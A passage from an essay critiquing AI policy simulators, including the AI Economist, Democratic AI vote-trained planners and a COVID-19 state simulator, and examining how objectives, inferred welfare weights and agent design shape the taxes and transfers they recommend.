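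### Changing the objective

The reversal described in the previous section, where Saez's taxes beat the US schedule on one objective and lose to it on the other, was most common with ten workers. The two systems are very different, since Saez's rates fall as income rises in this economy. If a government used this simulator to choose between them, the choice would therefore often depend on which objective it had picked.

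Part of the reversal may come from how Zheng and colleagues set up the comparison. They chose the best-performing elasticity for each objective separately, but always used welfare weights of one over income in Saez's formula. As the previous section showed, equality times productivity implies weights based on rank. When they scored policies on that objective, the planner had been trained on it, but the formula used weights that correspond to a different objective.

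The mismatch between inverse-income weights and rank weights can be small. For incomes of 10, 20, 30 and 140 coins, the inverse-income weights, scaled to average 1, are 2.10, 1.05, 0.70 and 0.15, and the rank weights are 2, 1.33, 0.67 and 0. Even so, a fair test would have used the rank weights in the formula.

How much the objective affected the planner's taxes depended on the population. With four workers on the Open-Quadrant map, the planner learned similar tax schedules for both objectives. With ten workers, the schedules diverged, and overall rates were lower when the objective was equality times productivity. A designer who tested only the four-worker version could have concluded that the choice of objective has little effect on taxes.

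In 2020 Salesforce, the software company where most of the team worked, announced that the system could "objectively automate policy design and evaluation" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A Real World AI Economist?*, 2020). Xue and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it produces "objective insights". The planner applies its formula without favouritism, but people choose the formula, and in this experiment that choice could reverse the ranking of two tax systems.

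### Changing the population

In Split-World, the planner's taxes depended on who had access to wood, even when its objective was always equality times productivity and skills were drawn in the same way. When the two most skilled workers started in the upper half, the planner taxed incomes of 204 to 510 coins at lower rates than incomes below 84. When they started in the lower half, it taxed the higher incomes at higher rates. A government with good data on skills but none on access to resources could not tell which schedule to use.

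Zheng and colleagues also measured how far apart the learned schedules were by taking the square root of the summed squared differences between their tax rates. The median distance was 0.15 between two runs of the same setting and 0.57 between runs of different settings. If the differences were spread evenly over seven brackets, these distances would correspond to about 6 and 22 percentage points per bracket.

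The larger figure does not isolate the effect of population. Each setting combines one of the six arrangements with one of the two objectives. Based on the reported numbers of runs, about 2,900 pairs of runs came from different settings. About 300 of these pairs differed only in who started in Split-World's upper half, and about 300 others differed only in the objective. Most of the rest differed in the map, the number of workers or several things at once.

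The population affected Saez's taxes too. Because Zheng and colleagues cut off the skill distribution at a maximum, their economy has fewer very high incomes than a true Pareto distribution would, and this is why Saez's rates fall with income. In the formula for the top bracket, $a$ equals $m/(m - 510)$, where 510 coins is the bracket's lower limit and $m$ is the average income of the people in it. If these people have a welfare weight of zero and the elasticity is 0.25, an average income of 1,020 coins gives an $a$ of 2 and a best top rate of 67%, while an average of 560 gives an $a$ of 11.2 and a rate of 26%. A survey that misses the very rich would bias a real calculation toward a lower top rate, even if nobody intended to favour them.

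Zheng and colleagues regard the differences between settings as evidence that their method adapts to each economy. That is reasonable if the simulated economy matches the one the policy will govern. But a government unsure which simulated population resembles its own has reason to be cautious, because the learned policy depends on the population. It would also struggle to check the tax schedules by common sense, because Zheng and colleagues say the economies are too complex for them to explain the schedules intuitively.

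### Why the measured elasticity gave poor results

Saez's formula uses an elasticity, which economists usually estimate from data. Zheng and colleagues estimated it at about 0.87 in the four-worker economy by training workers under a range of flat taxes and comparing total income with the share workers kept. They then tried many values in the formula and found that about 3 gave the highest welfare under both objectives. In the top-bracket example with $a = 2$, raising the elasticity from 0.87 to 3 lowers the best rate from 36% to 14%.

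They attribute much of the gap to trade. When the planner raised the rate on incomes of 204 to 510 coins, the most skilled worker bought fewer materials. Prices and sales fell, and the two least skilled workers earned less, even though they never reached that bracket. Saez's formula assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect other people's incomes. Using a higher elasticity in the formula lowers tax rates, which partly makes up for this error.

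The regression was poorly suited to detecting this effect because it used total income. When a builder pays a gatherer 5 coins for wood, the builder's income falls by 5 and the gatherer's rises by 5, so total income stays the same. A lower price for wood therefore makes gatherers poorer without changing the total, except through its effect on the number of houses built. The lower price still matters under both of the planner's objectives, which give more weight to the gatherers' loss than to the builders' gain.

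The simulation supports the familiar argument that taxing the rich harms the people who sell to them, but only for an economy like its own. In the example that Zheng and colleagues illustrate, one worker builds and the other three gather, so the gatherers depend heavily on a single customer. If many builders competed, one builder's decision to buy less would affect the gatherers much less. Shifting income between years may also account for some of the gap between 0.87 and 3.

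### Later versions and criticism

Zheng and colleagues write that their conclusions are not meant for the real world. They list as limitations the small number of workers, the lack of grounding in real data, the simple utility functions and the assumption that everyone behaves rationally. An earlier version of the study partly tested the rationality assumption by replacing the simulated workers with human players. The planner's taxes also beat the alternatives in that test, according to *Tax Relief the AI Way*. A follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), used real data to simulate policy in the pandemic.

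Independent replication has been difficult. Ponse, Plaat and colleagues (2024), in *EconoJax*, tried to rerun the original four-worker experiment. After a week they had completed about 150 million of the billion training steps, and the program often ran out of memory at that point. They built a faster version that trains in about 13 minutes, with 100 workers, no map and three tax brackets modelled on the Dutch ones.

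Ponse and colleagues' planner also maximised a product of equality and productivity, but unlike the original planner, it usually learned rates that rise with income. In some runs the rates fell with income or went up and down, which Ponse and colleagues explain as the planner using taxes to push people into work. Average utility was about the same as without taxes, but the median worker was clearly better off. Because they changed the population, the map and the brackets together, it's unclear which change made the taxes progressive. The results do show that the original schedule isn't a general feature of economies where people gather, trade and build. Ponse and colleagues warn that somebody could present an outcome as a real economic effect when the simulation was designed to produce it.

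*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calls the AI Economist's gains "suggestive rather than decisive", partly because the ranking depends on the objective. It adds that Zheng and colleagues do not say which equilibrium their training should reach or test whether different starting conditions lead to the same result. Their runs with different random seeds produced similar taxes, but this only partly answers the question about starting conditions because every run followed the same training plan.

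Larger simulations do not settle these questions. The survey describes a planner that Mi and colleagues trained in 2025 with 1,000 simulated households. GDP per person under this planner was four times as high as under Saez's taxes and nineteen times as high as under the 2022 US federal schedule. Saez's formula doesn't aim to maximise GDP, so this comparison again judges it by a goal it wasn't designed for. No real tax reform has multiplied output by nineteen, so the figure is more a reason to doubt the simulator's realism than to adopt the tax. *JaxMARL-BC* (2026) makes speed less of an obstacle by training macroeconomic models with many learning agents in seconds. Researchers could use that speed to repeat the AI Economist's comparisons while changing only the objective or only the population.

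### Changing who governs

All the AI Economist's experiments divide tax revenue equally among workers, and the planner can't change that rule. Dizaji's *A Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Study of Emergence of Social Classes* replaced it with a rule that paid only workers whose income in the previous year exceeded roughly 70% to 80% of the average. The planner's objective still treated everyone alike. The simulations used five workers and two maps, one with materials spread evenly and one with each material in separate bands.

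On the banded map, incomes and tax revenue fell to zero in three of four runs. Total income and the income of the worst-off worker were lower than on the even map, but equality was higher because the workers had become equally poor. Judging the two societies by equality alone would therefore favor the one that collapsed. The evidence is thin because Dizaji ran each combination of settings only once.

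Other variants add voting. In *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* (Dizaji, 2024), the votes rank building materials and do not set tax rates. The systems range from "Full-Libertarian" to "Full-Utilitarian", in which workers have no direct vote. "Utilitarian" here refers to collective rule and has little to do with adding up utilities. In earlier experiments that Dizaji summarises, the libertarian system produced more prosperity and less equality than the others. Among the systems with voting, an "inclusive" government did better on both prosperity and equality than an arbitrary or an extractive one.

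The results here also depended on the kind of simulated people. Workers trained by reinforcement learning built the most, relative to trading houses and building skills, under a middle system in which the government counts votes and acts on them. Language-model agents seemed to build the most houses under the utilitarian system when the objective of the program running the game was equality, and under the libertarian system when it was productivity. The two experiments measured building differently, and Dizaji describes the findings as exploratory.

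In these variants the workers vote on materials, but the designer still chooses the planner's objective. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), who include two of the AI Economist's creators, point out in *Social Environment Design Should be Further Developed for AI-based Policy-Making* that the original planner's goal was also fixed. They propose letting the simulated population vote on it.

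## Taking the objective from past policies or from votes

Some researchers try to avoid choosing the planner's objective themselves by inferring what a government values from its existing taxes. Others train a planner to win votes from people who have played under its rules. Both groups still have to decide how to interpret the evidence, and the results are sensitive to those decisions.

### Solving for the weights behind existing taxes

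Economists usually start with welfare weights and work out the best tax. The inverse-optimum method instead assumes that the current tax is the best one by the government's own standards, then solves for the weights that would make it so.

A flat tax shows how this works. Rearranging the earlier formula for the best flat rate gives

$$\bar{g} = 1 - \frac{e\,\tau}{1-\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is the tax rate and $e$ the elasticity of taxable income. As before, $\bar{g}$ is an average of the welfare weights in which high earners count for more, so a low value means that the government favours low earners. A 50% tax implies a $\bar{g}$ of 0.75 if the elasticity is 0.25. If the elasticity is 1, it implies a $\bar{g}$ of zero, and (unless some weights are negative) only people with no income at all can then have any weight. The same tax looks mildly egalitarian in one case and extreme in the other.

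Real tax systems have many rates, so economists repeat the exercise at each income. Bourguignon and Spadaro (2005), in *Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences*, explain it with a thought experiment. Suppose that the government raises the tax rate on a narrow band of income around $z$, so that everyone who earns more than that pays £1 extra. It collects the extra pounds, loses some revenue because people near $z$ now earn less, and shares out the rest equally. If the system was already optimal, the benefit of the shared money exactly offsets the harm to people above $z$. The revenue is a matter of fact, so the equation yields the average weight of the people above $z$. In the notation of Saez's formula,

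$$G(z) = 1 - a(z)\,e\,\frac{\tau(z)}{1-\tau(z)}$$

With a top rate of 50% and $a = 2$, the average weight on the rich is 0.5 if the elasticity is 0.25, zero if it is 0.5, and −0.5 if it is 0.75. A negative weight means taking money from the rich would count as a gain even if nobody received it. It also means the rate is so high that cutting it would raise more revenue, which would leave both the rich and everyone else better off.

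Bourguignon and Spadaro applied the method to France. They concluded that the French authorities either believed that people respond little to taxes (a low elasticity) or gave the richest taxpayers no positive weight. In 2005 they called the elasticity needed for negative weights unreasonably high, but the published version, *Tax-benefit revealed social preferences* (2012), described a scenario with negative weights as plausible. The sign of the weight on rich French taxpayers therefore depends on the assumed elasticity, which is not a measure of French values. *Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences in Europe and the US* (2014), which covers 17 EU countries and the United States, leaves less room to choose the elasticities because it estimates them from the same data as the incomes.

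### What Dutch parties' tax plans implied

Before each election, the main Dutch parties send detailed tax and benefit plans to the CPB, an official economic research bureau, which publishes their likely effects. *Redistributive Politics and the Tyranny of the Middle Class* (Zoutman, Jacobs and Jongen, 2016) uses the 2002 plans of four parties, ranging from the Socialist Party to the conservative-liberal VVD, to solve for each party's weights. It takes its elasticities from the CPB's model, so it assumes the same responses to tax as the bureau.

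As expected, the left-wing parties gave more weight to the poor than the right-wing parties did. But all four parties gave the most weight to people on middle incomes, and their weights hardly differed from those implied by the existing system.

The preference for the middle comes from how tax rates rose with income. A marginal rate at a given income raises money from everybody who earns more than that. Dutch rates were fairly low on the first euros earned and peaked near €30,000, the most common income, where households lost housing and child subsidies as they earned more. People on middle incomes so benefited from the low rates below them, while the high rates near €30,000 raised money from people who earned more than they did.

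It's doubtful that every party wanted this. The Socialist Party proposed a new tax credit for low earners that shrank once earnings rose above 130% of the minimum wage. Withdrawing the credit raised marginal tax rates above that threshold, so by this calculation the party favoured middle earners over the working poor even more than the existing system did, although the credit was aimed at low earners.

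Weights inferred from policy can also reflect mistakes rather than values. Zoutman and colleagues found slightly negative weights for the rich, though the published version, *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties* (Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman, 2017), puts them close to zero. With elasticities half as large, the weights become positive. Zoutman and colleagues suggest that the negative weights may have arisen because the CPB's budget figures left out people's responses to taxes, so a very high top rate would have seemed to raise money even if it actually lost some.

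### Lobbying, error and exclusion

These cases illustrate the main objection to the method, which is that it treats whatever a government does as what the government wants. The weights therefore also reflect successful lobbying, bad forecasts and the exclusion of people who cannot vote. Zoutman and colleagues explain their results by the influence of middle-income voters, the need to form coalitions and vested interests that block reform. They originally called their estimates "social welfare weights", but Jacobs and colleagues call them "political weights", which is a better name.

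One reply is that the weights can be useful without expressing anybody's values. Hendren (2020), in *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights*, treats each weight as a price, namely what it costs the government to make people at a given income $1 better off through the tax system. Hendren estimated these costs using all US income tax returns from 2012 and an elasticity of 0.3 for most taxpayers. The cost is about $1.15 for the lowest earners, because some of them adjust their earnings to get more of a larger tax credit. It is about $0.65 for the highest earners, because a lower rate leads them to earn more and the tax on the extra income recovers part of the cost.

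To give the poorest $1 through taxes, the government therefore has to take about $1.77 from the richest. Suppose a public project gives the poor $1 and costs the rich $1.50. The government could build it and then take the dollar back from the poor through taxes, which would let it give the rich $1.77. The poor would be no worse off and the rich would be 27 cents better off, so even someone indifferent to inequality can approve of the project. Average US household income grew by about $18,300 between 1979 and 2012. By the same reasoning, Hendren finds that this growth was worth only about $15,000 after accounting for the cost of spreading it evenly.

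This is a good defence of the weights as a test for projects, but like the defence of total income, it relies on compensation that the government may never pay. Hendren also assumes that a tax on one group doesn't change what other groups earn. That assumption fails in the AI Economist's game, where taxing the most skilled builder lowered the gatherers' incomes.

This defence does not support using the weights in a tax planner. The weights make current taxes optimal by construction, so a planner that maximises welfare with those weights, in a simulator with the same elasticities, should recommend no change. Any reform it does recommend comes from some difference between the simulator and the model used to infer the weights.

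Elected governments have more right to set priorities than programmers do, which is another argument for taking the weights from past policies. But voters elect governments partly to change their predecessors' taxes, and using the old weights in a planner would tie a new government to the previous one's choices. The weights are more useful for checking a plan. A Socialist who learns that the party's plan favours people on middle incomes can decide whether to change the plan or defend it.

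### The pandemic simulator

*Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, the follow-up to the AI Economist by Alexander Trott and colleagues, also takes its objective from past policy. It simulates the American response to COVID-19 with 51 agents, one for each state and Washington, D.C., plus a planner that represents the federal government. Each state agent sets its restrictions on a ten-level scale of strictness. Stricter rules slow infection but raise unemployment. The planner chooses a daily payment to residents of up to about $55 per person.

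Each state agent and the planner maximises its own version of

$$F = \alpha H + (1-\alpha)E$$

$H$ is a health index based on deaths and $E$ is an index of economic output. Trott and colleagues scaled both so that the loosest policy gives $H = 0$ and $E = 1$, and the strictest gives $H = 1$ and $E = 0$. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the priority given to health.

They wanted the $\alpha$ that best explained what each state had actually done. Finding it requires knowing what else the state could have achieved, because the $\alpha$ that gives the real outcome the highest score is 1 whenever $H$ is larger than $E$, and 0 whenever $E$ is larger. Suppose that a state's real policy produced $H = 0.75$ and $E = 0.5$. Its score is $0.5 + 0.25\alpha$, which is highest when $\alpha$ is 1, as if the state cared only about health.

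Trott and colleagues filled this gap with an assumed curve, $E = (1-H)^x$, which runs between the loosest and strictest policies. They chose $x$ so that the curve passes through the real outcome, and then chose the $\alpha$ for which that outcome scores higher than any other point on the curve. They don't print a formula for the result, but setting the slope of the score to zero gives

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} = x(1-H)^{x-1}$$

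In the example, $x$ is 0.5 and the ratio is 1, so $\alpha$ is 0.5. The method works only if $x$ is below 1. Otherwise the formula picks out the lowest score on the curve instead of the highest.

The fit attributes every difference in outcomes to a difference in priorities. A second state with the same health index of 0.75, but with an economic index of 0.7 because of better management or luck, would have a fitted $\alpha$ of about 0.42. This value implies that the second state cared less about health than the first, even though it protected health equally well and kept more of its output.

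With the fitted values, the learned policies raised federal welfare by 4.7% compared with a simulation of the real policies, and 33 of the 51 state-level agents gained. The learned restrictions were stricter at the start of the pandemic and eased sooner. There were considerably fewer deaths, but unemployment was higher on average.

These gains undermine the assumption used to fit $\alpha$, that the real policies were the best available. Hindsight may explain some of the gains, since Trott and colleagues trained the policies in a simulator built with data from all of 2020, which governors did not have in March of that year. The simulator was also only moderately accurate. For early 2021, which they had kept out of the fitting, it accounted for 54% of the variation in unemployment and 35% of the variation in deaths.

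The payments show more clearly what the objective leaves out. Real payments came to $630 billion, while the learned policy paid about $35 billion. The federal index counts a payment to households as output, but then subtracts the same sum plus the cost of borrowing it. A payment can therefore raise the federal score only by persuading a state to keep stricter rules. The gap doesn't show that the rest of the real payments were wasted, because the index leaves out the benefit to households, such as a laid-off waiter being able to pay the rent.

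Trott and colleagues then multiplied the federal ratio of health to economy, $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, by four. This would raise an $\alpha$ of 0.5, for example, to 0.8. Payments rose about 125-fold, to $4.4 trillion. Few officials could say with confidence whether 0.5 or 0.8 described their own priorities, and fitting $\alpha$ to past policies can't determine which is right if a little good management is enough to change the estimate.

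A single number with this much influence is also easy to abuse. In Salesforce's *Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design using the AI Economist*, Trott and colleagues report a warning from outside reviewers that officials might adjust such a simulator until it produced the result they wanted. Salesforce responded by keeping interactive controls off its public website and asking anyone who wanted the code to state a purpose. Trott and colleagues also say future users should set their priorities first instead of inferring them afterwards.

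### Training a planner to win votes

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) used votes instead of a welfare formula as the planner's objective. The planner had to choose a rule for dividing money among players in a game so that as many of them as possible would vote to keep that rule.

Four people play the game for ten rounds. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three receive equal amounts of between 2 and 10 coins. Players decide how many coins to keep and how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule then divides it among the players. Suppose the richer player has 10 coins and contributes 5, and the others have 4 each and contribute everything. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2, and three standard rules divide it as follows.

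| Rule | Basis for sharing the fund | Richer player gets | Each other player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of own coins contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Under equal shares, a player who contributes a coin gets back only 0.4 coins, and real players contributed less and less as the game went on. The libertarian rule makes contributing profitable for everyone but keeps the initial inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the richer player in the example puts in 5 coins and gets 3.9 back. Poorer players learned to contribute more under this rule, but the richer player did not.

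Koster and colleagues first collected games from about 4,000 people and trained neural networks to imitate the players. Each network predicts how much a person will contribute next, given the game so far. The simulated players also vote. They tend to vote for the rule that pays them more relative to the coins they started with, because this relative payout best predicted real votes in the early games.

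Koster and colleagues then trained the planner in games with the imitation players. The planner took as input what each player had and contributed, and its output was a split of the fund. Training adjusted these splits to win more votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which was the toughest opponent, having won a simulated tournament among blends of the three standard rules. New groups of people then played ten rounds under the planner's rule and ten under a rival, and voted on which to use for a last set of rounds. Koster and colleagues used data from such games to improve the imitation players, and repeated the process.

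The resulting rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one, except that it pays almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half of their coins. It won 66.2% of the votes against strict egalitarianism, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule.

The narrowest of these wins, over the liberal egalitarian rule, depended on the mix of games. The planner's rule took 64.5% of the votes when all four players started with 10 coins, but 43.5% when three of them started with only 2. Its share across all the games with unequal starting points was 50.9%. Koster and colleagues pooled the two most unequal conditions and found no reliable difference between the rules. The evidence that the planner improved on the best standard rule is therefore much stronger for games with equal starting points than for games with unequal ones.

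Two further contests tested whether the human data and the AI were necessary. Koster and colleagues trained another planner on rational players, who adjust their contributions to earn as much as they can, and 57.2% of people preferred the original. With unequal starting points, the rival planner had learned to pay mostly the three poorer players. The richer player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off, including the poorer players. When everyone started equal, the two planners were about equally popular, so the human data mattered mainly when players started unequal.

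In the last contest, the planner's rule won 63.3% of the votes against human referees, who earned £2 for each vote they received. The referees tended to give too little to poorer players who had contributed most of what they had. All 61 had played the game before and trained for up to an hour, but they had practised on only three full games and a short refresher, while the planner had trained on roughly ten million simulated games. The result is impressive for the planner but weak evidence about what experienced human policymakers could do.

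### The weights inside a vote

Maximising votes looks like a way to avoid choosing welfare weights, but a planner that does so still has them. An imitation player's chance $p$ of voting for the planner's rule follows an S-shaped curve, which depends on the difference between the two rules' total payouts divided by the player's starting coins, $c$. One more coin for that player raises the expected number of votes by

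$$\frac{1.4\,p(1-p)}{c}$$

where 1.4 is the steepness of the curve that Koster and colleagues chose. This expression is the player's welfare weight. If two players are equally undecided, a coin for the one who started with 2 counts five times as much as a coin for the one who started with 10. Because the starting coins are fixed in advance, this weighting by $1/c$ avoids the perverse effect of dividing utility by current income.

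The other factor, $p(1-p)$, is harder to defend as a view of justice. It is largest for a player who is equally likely to vote for or against the rule. A player who is 95% certain to vote either for or against it has about a fifth of the weight of an undecided player with the same starting coins. The planner therefore has most to gain by pleasing swing voters, as political parties do.

One advantage of these weights over those in the AI Economist is that the division by starting coins comes from how people voted and not from the researchers' own views. However, in a questionnaire after the vote, the best predictor of a player's choice was which rule the player thought would leave them better off. The votes therefore mostly combined players' own interests, and only in small part their judgements about what was fair to the group.

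### What a majority can't settle

A majority vote ignores how much people gain or lose. In the earlier four-person example, policy A leaves people with 10, 20, 30 and 140 coins. An alternative that leaves them with 11, 21, 31 and 40 would win by three votes to one if each person voted for the policy that gave them more. Three people would gain a coin each, the fourth would lose 100, and total income would fall by almost half. The curve in the imitation players' voting formula responds to small differences in payout, but it soon flattens out. Once a player is sure to vote against a rule, making that player much worse off has almost no effect on the planner's objective.

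Koster and colleagues acknowledge the danger of a tyranny of the majority but argue that it is less acute in their game because the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged, as in real income distributions. The experiment with rational players suggests another reason why the planner treated the richer player reasonably well. That player supplied much of the fund and could stop contributing. A minority that is poor, or whose members need expensive care, lacks that leverage, and the voting rule alone would not protect it. Koster and colleagues mention adding constraints to the objective to protect particular groups, much as laws protect minorities. Someone would still have to choose the groups and the protections, because maximising votes does not determine them.

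Who votes also matters. Koster and colleagues invited users in Britain and the United States from Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, two websites where people do small tasks for pay. They did not record personal information, which protected the players' privacy but means that nobody can check whether the voters resembled either country's population, or reweight the votes to correct for missing groups. The experiment can therefore show that these players preferred the rule, but not that people in general would.

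The voting procedure gave people a good reason to vote honestly. A rule's chance of being used in the last rounds equalled its share of the group's four votes, so each vote for a rule raised that chance by 25 percentage points. Koster and colleagues say that this left no room for strategic voting, which is correct for a choice between two rules. The games did not use majority rule, so a player who was outvoted three to one still had a one-in-four chance of getting the rule they wanted.

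With three or more options and a single winner, voters often do better by not voting for a favourite that can't win. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a different kind of manipulation, in which people who know that an AI system will learn from their behaviour may act in ways meant to steer it. For instance, a group of rich players could refuse to contribute during data collection so that the planner learns to treat them generously, and nothing in the training method prevents this.

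Researchers also chose the planner's competitors, which matters because a rule can win every election if its opponents are weak. Koster and colleagues describe this choice as one way humans keep control. A follow-up called HCMD-zero, summarised by Tacchetti and colleagues, removes it. People vote between two versions of a random rule, imitation players learn from the votes, and a new planner trains to beat the rules people have already tried. After about seven cycles, the result was more popular than strong rules designed by humans. Researchers no longer need to guess what a good rule looks like, but they still decide who plays, what the game is and how to count the votes.

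For groups whose members disagree, Tacchetti and colleagues suggest choosing participants more carefully, for example by a lottery designed to produce a representative panel, and using more sophisticated voting rules. They also argue that voting alone captures only a small part of democracy, because people normally deliberate, change their minds and act through institutions before a decision is made. The players in Koster and colleagues' game could not talk to one another. Involving the communities that a policy affects would be a larger change and polling language-model personas would be cheaper, but each raises its own problems.

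### Asking people for their weights

Surveys are more direct, because researchers can ask people about gains and losses to strangers. In the common "leaky bucket" question, the government takes £100 from someone who earns £40,000 and gives it to someone who earns £20,000, but some of the money is lost on the way. Respondents say how much has to arrive for the transfer to be worthwhile. Someone who answers £50 thinks a pound is worth twice as much to the poorer person. If weights fall smoothly with income, as in the Green Book's formula, that answer corresponds to an exponent of 1. The Green Book's exponent of 1.3 corresponds to an answer of about £41.

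Respondents will disagree, and the survey doesn't determine how to combine their answers. If half of them say £80 and half say £20, the average answer is £50 and the exponent is 1. One could instead average the weights that the answers imply. The first group values the poorer person's pound at 1.25 times the richer person's and the second group at 5 times, so the average weight is 3.125 and the exponent is about 1.6. Both methods count every respondent equally, but the second leads to considerably more redistribution.

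People's answers also depend on more than income. Saez and Stantcheva, who proposed the generalised weights described earlier, ran an online survey in which they asked Americans to compare two people who earned the same amount, one by working long hours at a low wage and the other by working part-time at a high wage. Many respondents thought the first deserved a tax break more, though a majority saw no difference. Respondents also ranked people without work, putting those who were disabled first and those who weren't looking for a job last.

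A planner can use such answers only if its simulated people have the relevant traits. The AI Economist's workers differ in skill and in how much they work, so its designers could give extra weight to those who work long hours. But none of the workers is disabled or looking for a job, so the planner could not apply the respondents' judgements about those groups.

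## What simulated people are able to want and do

A simulation can show a harm only if some simulated person can suffer it. Suppose a government raises the pension age from 65 to 70. A roofer with a bad back, a woman who had planned to look after her grandchildren, and somebody who will die at 71 would lose far more than others. Whether these losses appear in the results depends on how the modeller specified the agents and the policies, whatever the objective.

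### The choices behind an agent

The choice of unit, such as a person, a household or a state, determines who makes decisions and whose welfare counts in the objective. These can be different units. For example, a couple may decide together when to retire, but each partner has their own health and pension.

Modellers also choose how agents may differ. In the AI Economist's simpler economy, the 100 workers differ only in their hourly wage. All low earners have low skill, and nobody is ill, faces discrimination or cares for a relative. In such a model, a higher pension age would be no harder on a roofer than on an office worker with the same wage.

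Utility determines what agents can want. Mi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *EconGym*, a platform for building economic simulators, give every person the same formula for each period:

$$u = \frac{c^{1-\sigma}}{1-\sigma} - \frac{h^{1+\gamma}}{1+\gamma}$$

Here $c$ is consumption, $h$ is hours of paid work, and $\sigma$ and $\gamma$ are constants. If consumption is the same, a day in hospital, a day with a grandchild and a day on the beach all produce the same utility, because $h$ is zero in each case.

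Agents can also be more or less rational. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a method in which each household knows its own budget, preferences and income risks exactly. Such a household would start saving as soon as the government announced a later pension age. Real people may miss the announcement and reach 65 without enough money, which cannot happen to perfect planners. How rational agents are can also affect which policy wins, as it did in Koster and colleagues' voting game.

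People in EconGym choose how much to save, how many hours to work and how much of their savings to put into risky investments. They can't retrain, move to another region or claim a disability benefit, so a policy that works through any of those responses would appear to do nothing.

Agents don't always use the actions they are given. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) simulated a Nepalese town with 100 language-model agents, in which business owners could change their prices. When tourist arrivals were 12 times as high, business revenue was 4.6 times as high, but the owners changed only about 0.3% of the 3,981 menu prices. Wages hardly moved either. Anyone using this town to study a tourism subsidy could conclude that it does little for workers, when wages may have hardly moved because the agents rarely think of changing a price or a wage.

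A planner can choose only the policies that the modeller has coded. TaxAI, for instance, had no universal payment before *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* introduced one. EconGym's pension authority sets a single retirement age, so it cannot let roofers retire earlier than other workers. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, warn that a simulation without the relevant institutions may be unable to represent a policy at all, or may reduce it to an instruction in a prompt.

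### A household as one agent

Many simulators give each household one budget and one decision-maker. *S²-MAS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does so for 500 million synthetic households. Modelers usually assume that everyone in a household is equally well off.

Suppose a couple has £40,000 a year after tax, all earned by one partner. The simulator treats each partner as having £20,000. If the earner keeps £30,000 and the other partner gets £10,000, their total log utility is the same as if each had about £17,300. The simulator's score doesn't include this loss, or the benefit of policies that would reduce it. If the government withdraws a £2,000 tax break from the earner and pays £2,000 to the other partner, who keeps it, household income doesn't change, so neither does the score. But the split is now £28,000 and £12,000, which gives the same total log utility as about £18,300 each.

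In the late 1970s, Britain replaced a tax allowance that mostly raised fathers' take-home pay with Child Benefit, which went to mothers. The economists Shelly Lundberg, Robert Pollak and Terence Wales reported in 1997 that spending on women's and children's clothing rose relative to men's at about the same time. Other changes in those years may have contributed. Still, a model with one agent per household could not have predicted any shift, because the money stayed in the same household.

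Splitting the household into two agents requires a rule for how they share income, and most income surveys don't record how couples do this. A modeller can run the simulation twice, once with equal sharing and once with each partner keeping their own income. If the same policy does best in both runs, the missing information doesn't matter for that choice.

### Unpaid care

Suppose a mother who looks after her child for 20 hours a week takes a job for those hours. Ignoring tax, she earns £240 and pays £180 for childcare, so the family has £60 more to spend. GDP rises by about £420, since it includes both her work and the childcare worker's, but £180 of that is care the child was already receiving.

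A planner that maximises GDP counts the whole £420 as a gain. Maximising utility with EconGym's formula introduces different errors. The formula contains no childcare, so it adds £240 to the mother's consumption, or £60 if the modeller subtracts the fee. It also subtracts 20 hours of leisure that she never had. These errors have opposite effects, so the simulator could make the move look better or worse than it is.

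One remedy is to divide each person's time $T$ into paid work $h$, unpaid care $k$ and leisure $\ell$, and to keep track of the care $q$ that the child receives, where $b$ is the number of hours bought:

$$T = h + k + \ell, \qquad q = k + b$$

When the mother takes the job, her hours of paid work ($h$) and the hours of nursery care ($b$) each rise by 20, and her own hours of childcare ($k$) fall by 20. Her leisure and the child's total hours of care stay the same, so the only changes left are the £60 and any difference the family sees between her care and the nursery's. National time-use surveys record unpaid hours, but usually for different people from those in the income surveys.

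This omission can affect large results. *Economic World Model*, for example, uses EconGym's utility formula. In the earlier test by Mi and colleagues, a language model used this simulator to choose taxes that raise GDP. Total working hours in 2025 were 13% higher than without the simulator, or 15% higher with an epidemic. The simulation doesn't record whether the extra hours replaced child care, study or rest. When the goal was welfare instead, using the simulator led the language model to choose taxes that cut hours by 12% and GDP by 11%. The value placed on time outside paid work can therefore determine whether the advice is to raise or lower taxes, and this simulator values all such time equally.

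### A state as one agent

The AI Economist team's pandemic simulator, described earlier, scores each US state as a whole on deaths and economic output. Suppose 5,000 people die in a state of 10 million, a rate of 50 per 100,000. The health index is the same whether the deaths are spread evenly or a minority of 1 million people suffers 1,500 of them, a rate of 150 per 100,000 compared with 39 for everyone else. Similarly, a rise of 4 percentage points in unemployment could affect all workers equally, or it could be 20 points among the fifth who work in restaurants, hotels and shops and zero among the rest.

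In the real pandemic, older Americans died at far higher rates than younger ones, and Black, Hispanic and Native American people died at higher rates than white people of the same age. Job losses were concentrated in work that people couldn't do from home. Two policies with identical state totals could distribute deaths and job losses very differently, and the planner would rate them equally. It also couldn't have given the worst-hit groups extra help, because it could only make equal payments to every resident.

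Treating states as decision-makers is reasonable, since governors set many of the restrictions, but treating the state's index as the welfare of its residents is a mistake. A modeller could keep the 51 decision-makers and still estimate deaths and job losses by age, race and occupation within each state.

### One representative household or many unequal ones

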